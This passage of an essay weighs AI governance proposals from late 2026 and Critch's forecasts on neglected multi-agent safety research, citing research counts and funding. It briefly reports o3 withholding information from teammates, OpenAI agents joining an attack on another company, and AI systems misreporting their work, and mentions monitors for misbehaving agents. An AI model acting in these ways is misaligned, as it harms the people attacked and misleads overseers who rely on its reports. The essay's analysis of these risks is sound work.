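OpenAI went further on 30 November, though only with a proposal. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards work before passing each one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their argument that, even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI's leaders now shared a version of Critch's 2020 worry about a world of aligned systems too complicated for people to follow.

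Rivals can keep such a pact only if they can measure what it limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI suggested using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a lower number means better prediction.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could use trial and reward to make its model much better at, say, breaking into computers, without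 improving its text prediction. OpenAI had paused that kind of training in the summer.

So within a week, two fierce competitors were publicly discussing how to limit themselves, and one had shared data to help. No board in the production web scenario gets this far. But neither competitor has given anything up under the proposal, and neither will unless they find a measure both trust.

### Washington, Beijing and autonomous weapons

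Shulman's argument relies more on governments than on companies, but the evidence that governments would stop a race is weaker. On the day of the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" AI. In early November, according to Reuters, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. By accepting limits only if the United States keeps its lead, Trump is refusing in advance any disadvantage that China does not share.

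The United States and China have had some contact. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *Flash War*, where a false report starts the fighting, a phone call might save everyone. A hotline costs almost nothing, but it does not limit what either country builds. Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping the export controls meant to hold China back. Both aims may be sensible, but the controls give China more reason to doubt the offer of a deal.

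Military AI should be the best case for Shulman's comparison, since the weapons could be used against the leaders themselves. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start writing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text. According to The Science Diplomat, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

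Nine days later, an internal Pentagon memo set out plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would unite American drone programmes. According to DefenseScoop, the command is meant to begin work by 1 October 2027, about a year before the experts' text is due. Putting drones under one command is far from letting machines decide when to retaliate, and the United States could still accept rules later. By then, though, the rules would have to restrain a command already in operation, and rivals would have had a year to build their own in response.

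## Was research on many-agent risk neglected, and where should more effort go?

Slow talks like those in Geneva fit Critch's 2021 prediction that companies and countries would fail to agree on limits unless researchers made significant progress on how AI-assisted rivals can bargain. He wanted more people to work on that problem. Several alignment researchers replied that newcomers would do more good elsewhere. The dispute was about what one more person could achieve in each field. Enough time has passed to compare some of Critch's forecasts with events.

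### The next researcher

Critch believed that another researcher like Christiano would do more to prevent extinction by working on problems with many AI systems and many owners, which would greatly affect what owners want their AI to do. Christiano took him to mean that companies would try so hard to align their systems that another researcher would barely change the odds, but Critch said this was not his position. He hoped to recruit people who would otherwise have worked on making AI more capable, and did not want existing alignment researchers to switch unless they were naturally interested.

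Critch said he would send the next researcher to alignment instead if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want, but he did not expect them to stop.

In 2011, after thinking about a talk by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, Critch concluded that deep learning would take off and create a need for a lot of alignment work. By 2020 he had a similar worry that alignment itself would take off and create a need for what he called "AI civility" work. He expected many alignment researchers to think it was too soon for that, just as AI researchers had once thought it was too soon for alignment.

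In a simple model, the benefit of research on a problem is *V* times the logarithm of the number of people working on it, where *V* is the problem's importance. If *n* people already work on it, the next one adds about *V*/*n*. Estimates for 2025 suggest that roughly 600 people work on alignment and 25 on interactions among many AI systems. With those numbers, a newcomer adds more to the smaller field unless alignment is at least 24 times as important. The model assumes that effort produces progress equally well in both fields, and most objections to Critch's claim challenged that assumption.

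### Useful goal, wrong tools?

Christiano agreed that better coordination was valuable. But he thought that coordinating reasonably well-aligned AI systems would be much like coordinating people, so improving how existing people and institutions work together would usually do more good than training AI systems to interact (multi-agent reinforcement learning) or designing algorithms for group decisions (computational social choice). In the comments on Critch's 2020 post, he suggested instead improving laws and institutions directly, in anticipation of AI, or making AI better at the tasks most useful for guiding society. He considered the latter one of the most important kinds of research apart from alignment.

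Critch accepted much of this but thought Christiano undervalued technical inventions. He gave the example of smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. They came from a technical insight, and they let strangers make deals that neither side can quietly break. This is a fair example of what research can add, but a smart contract can enforce only what a computer can check. It is much easier for a program to confirm that a payment arrived than that a board really supervises its AI.

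Christiano also pointed out that better cooperation makes future problems arrive sooner, because human activity causes most of them. He guessed that improving cooperation was still a better tradeoff than giving people bigger brains, but a worse one than making their beliefs more accurate. Critch agreed, but added that some beliefs are self-fulfilling. For example, a country that becomes convinced its rival will cheat may cheat first.

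Sammy Martin defended the technical work, arguing that studying how trained agents behave when their interests conflict might show that AI systems fail to cooperate in ways that people don't, and that a particular regulation would help. Martin said nobody could rule this out before doing the research, and asked why anyone would rely on alignment alone when the alternative was relatively neglected. Christiano agreed that it was too early to rule this out, but was asking why Critch thought the alternative much more important "even before considering neglectedness".

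Later experiments give Martin some support. In them, OpenAI's o3 withheld information from its teammates when sharing it had no downside, which probably no one could have learned by studying human institutions.

### Could the work wait for better AI?

Shulman doubted that research on multi-agent reinforcement learning was especially helpful, because he expected aligned AI to take over such work eventually. AI could take over much alignment research too, but people cannot safely leave alignment to a system they don't yet trust. If they solve alignment first, they can trust the AI that works on cooperation.

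Google DeepMind (2026), in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, expected millions of agents built by different organisations to be negotiating and trading with one another soon. This may happen before anyone has AI that is both trustworthy and good at research on many-agent risk, in which case people will have to rely on what human researchers have already learned. The coordination problems among AI developers, which Shulman thought more important, also have to be addressed before such an AI exists, though they require agreements more than experiments on agents.

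Rohin Shah thought researchers should choose a topic mainly by what interests them. After many conversations with Critch, he had decided that knowing which topic was better for the next researcher was not very important. Suppose that progress on alignment is worth 20% more than the same amount of progress on coordination, but one researcher would make twice as much progress on coordination because it fascinates her. She then does about 67% more good by choosing coordination. Shah's advice is sound if the topics differ less in value than a person's productivity differs between them. If a newcomer can do 24 times as much good in the smaller field, as the simple model implies when both problems are equally important, few people's interests would outweigh that.

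Another commenter, Daniel Filan, questioned Critch's enthusiasm for research that helps regulators hold companies to account, because regulation can protect established companies from competitors, and people who don't understand an activity can write rules that prevent legitimate uses of it. A researcher who makes a bad rule technically feasible may do harm. Critch answered that Europe's data-protection law was valuable, even if its details were imperfect, because it had prompted governments to start deciding what systems may learn about people. He agreed with Filan that researchers should support only legitimate demands.

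### Learning from a field that scored 2/10

In 2021 Critch said he had heavily promoted multi-agent reinforcement learning the year before. He had scored it 6/10 for educational value but only 2/10 for helpfulness, because he expected companies to use it mainly for fleets of machines.

Critch saw the most promise in projects that looked for ways to make agents cooperate when different groups had trained them separately and given them competing goals. Such methods might prevent destructive conflicts between fleets of agents, though he repeated the warning from ARCHES that machines might cooperate with each other and exclude people.

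Critch valued the field as education because researchers in it see firsthand how hard it is to make a group of agents behave well. He thought most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries came from the complexity of such groups, and from people underestimating that complexity until it caused harm. He was most interested in agents that have competing goals, train separately and can communicate, because AI systems from different institutions will probably interact that way.

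The advice is awkward to follow because a doctoral student usually learns a field by publishing in it, and a company can use the published results to run its fleet whatever the student intended. Someone who took Critch's scores seriously would study these systems and then apply the lessons elsewhere, perhaps to accountability, which he scored much higher for helpfulness.

### The neglect scores

Critch also estimated how neglected each field was in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. A higher score means more neglect.

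| Field | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Computational social choice | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Agent foundations | 9/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |

Nobody can grade these forecasts until 2030, but several already look accurate. Critch predicted that preference learning would never be neglected, mainly because of the advertising industry. It has since become a standard part of training chatbots, so he was right about the result for a somewhat different reason. He also expected companies to take up interpretability because it would help them develop products. By 2026 OpenAI was running detectors on its models' internal activity, though to catch misbehaving agents.

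Accountability is harder to judge. Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors, which is closer to the drug-industry rules Critch wanted than anything in 2020, but those promises are weak evidence about how much technical research on auditing exists.

Critch's neglect score of 0/10 for multi-agent reinforcement learning applies to the whole field, which he did not expect to become more concerned with society as it grew. A field can be crowded while almost nobody in it works on preventing extinction, so the score is compatible with his 2021 prediction to Christiano that researchers concerned with existential risk would probably neglect multi/multi delegation for at least another three to five years. One of his main reasons was that people like Christiano were sceptical of the work.

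Companies have also used groups of agents much as Critch predicted. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 funding call from the Cooperative AI Foundation, says that in most present-day cases a single actor runs a team of agents. But companies can build such teams from language models without multi-agent reinforcement learning, so their use doesn't show that the field has grown.

### Papers and people in 2025

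The best available count of research by topic comes from the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. Its writers warn that they specialize in almost none of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry. The table counts the papers they list under each heading.

| Kind of research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping or monitoring models from the outside | 222 | 29% |
| Studying the inside of models, including interpretability | 202 | 26% |
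| Testing what models can do and how they behave | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Many agents, many people and institutions | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to help align AI | 25 | 3% |
| Designs meant to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

These totals leave out 53 papers that the review lists under individual companies. The 8% for many agents, people and institutions also overstates the share of work on Critch's topic. Only 24 of the 62 papers are about aligning several AI systems, 12 on theory and 12 on tools. Another 13 cover subjects beyond single agents, such as AI-assisted institutions and economies, which are closer to gradual disempowerment. Most of the rest are about whose values or which social rules AI should follow.

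Staff numbers show a similar pattern. The review estimates that the equivalent of 10 full-time researchers work on theory for aligning several AIs, and 10 to 15 on tools. Some people, including Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, are listed under both, so the combined total may be lower than the sum of the two estimates. The review estimates 100 to 200 for reverse-engineering neural networks, which is only one branch of interpretability.

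According to a separate estimate from September 2025, about 620 people worked at active technical AI safety organisations. Only 11 were at the two groups classed as working on multi-agent alignment, and about five more were at the Alignment of Complex Systems group, where Kulveit works. The estimate classifies people by their organisation's main topic, so it misses those who study multi-agent problems inside large organisations such as Google DeepMind. Even so, both estimates suggest that Critch's forecast of continued neglect held for at least four years.

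### Money and institutions

Some growth had started before Critch made that forecast. In December 2020, Allan Dafoe, who had co-written the work on structural risk, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* with a group made up mostly of DeepMind researchers with a background in multi-agent learning. Critch welcomed the paper because people who worried about extinction had rarely worked with people who studied groups of agents.

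The Cooperative AI Foundation followed in 2021, with a $15 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation's early grants included $500,000 to set up Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which studies the foundations of cooperation between AI systems.

Research on this topic grew faster from 2025. That year Hammond et al. described seven factors that can make interactions between AI systems dangerous. One, selection pressure, covers the competition in Critch's production web. Others include differences in what agents know, difficulty in making binding commitments, and groups of agents that behave like a single new agent. Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) examined the possibility that highly capable AI will first appear as a network of specialised systems, none of which is an AGI by itself. Research on gradual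 disempowerment also spread through lists of suggested projects and workshops, such as the one where Beren Millidge spoke in December 2025.

In June 2026 Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA, with support from Google.org, offered up to $10 million for research on large groups of agents. At its maximum, this single round would equal two-thirds of the foundation's original commitment. Google DeepMind said that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation, a reason close to Critch's. The Cooperative AI Foundation names Critch and Krueger's 2020 report among the earlier work behind the funding call.

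The call also applies Critch's argument about neglect, since reviewers ask whether a market or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem an applicant proposes to work on. Companies may take part but cannot lead a project. Most grants would be small by industry standards, at up to $300,000 for exploratory work and up to $1 million for larger projects, over one or two years.

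Governments have begun to pay attention too. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists "multi-agent stability" among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

The field is still unsettled. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) that it was too early to judge the long-term effect of many of its grants. In *Chief Executive Officer*, the advertisement for its first chief executive, the foundation said that agents were entering society much sooner than expected and that even its understanding of what cooperative AI means might have to change.

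The Cooperative AI Foundation appointed its first CEO in September 2026, and its chair, Gillian Hadfield, said it was time to "accelerate and scale" (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). But the foundation's PhD fellowship no longer offers tuition or living stipends (*Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*). Fellows receive $7,000 a year for computing and conferences and $600 for wellbeing, which will help students who already have funding more than it will bring new people into the field.

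### Companies paid, but the problem remained

Critch was right that companies would pay for alignment. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists "most of the industry" as funding work that adjusts models after their initial training. It estimates that more than 100 people build safeguards such as filters and monitors, mostly with money from the big laboratories. But spending looks uneven. The review lists 21 papers under Anthropic, 14 under Google DeepMind, 12 under OpenAI and 6 under Meta, but none under xAI or Chinese laboratories. It could easily have missed some papers, because each entry was based on two hours of searching.

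Companies also paid for some of the work that Critch expected them to neglect. Google DeepMind has funded research on aligning several AIs, and OpenAI has funded research on fitting AI into human practices and institutions. A company that sells agents has a commercial reason to care how they behave when they meet other agents, but less reason to pay for research that would help outsiders restrain the company.

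This spending has not been enough. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on another company, and Redwood Research found that current systems often misreport their work. Although many agents took part in the attack, it was a failure of alignment because OpenAI did not want its agents to attack anyone. That supports Christiano's view that a well-funded problem can still need more people. Critch said he would change his mind if companies stopped trying to align their systems. They haven't, so his advice stands by that test, but the test doesn't measure whether they succeed.

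The case for moving another researcher is therefore strongest for work that companies have little reason to fund and that people need done before they can hand the problem to AI. One example is finding a measure of AI progress that rivals can check and trust, which OpenAI and Anthropic still lacked in December 2026. Another is building realistic tests in which agents serve different organisations, a priority in the 2026 funding call. The case is weaker for general work on making agents cooperate, because companies already want their own fleets of agents to do so.

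Christiano prefers improving institutions directly, and the number of people doing such work has grown faster than the number doing technical research. By the same estimate used for technical staff, the number working on AI safety through policy, governance and advocacy rose from about 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025, while the technical field grew from about 300 to 600. The policy figure is probably too high, because some of the institutes it includes also work on broader questions of AI ethics. Little of the new multi-agent money will go to policy work, since the 2026 call excludes lobbying and research that advocates specific laws.
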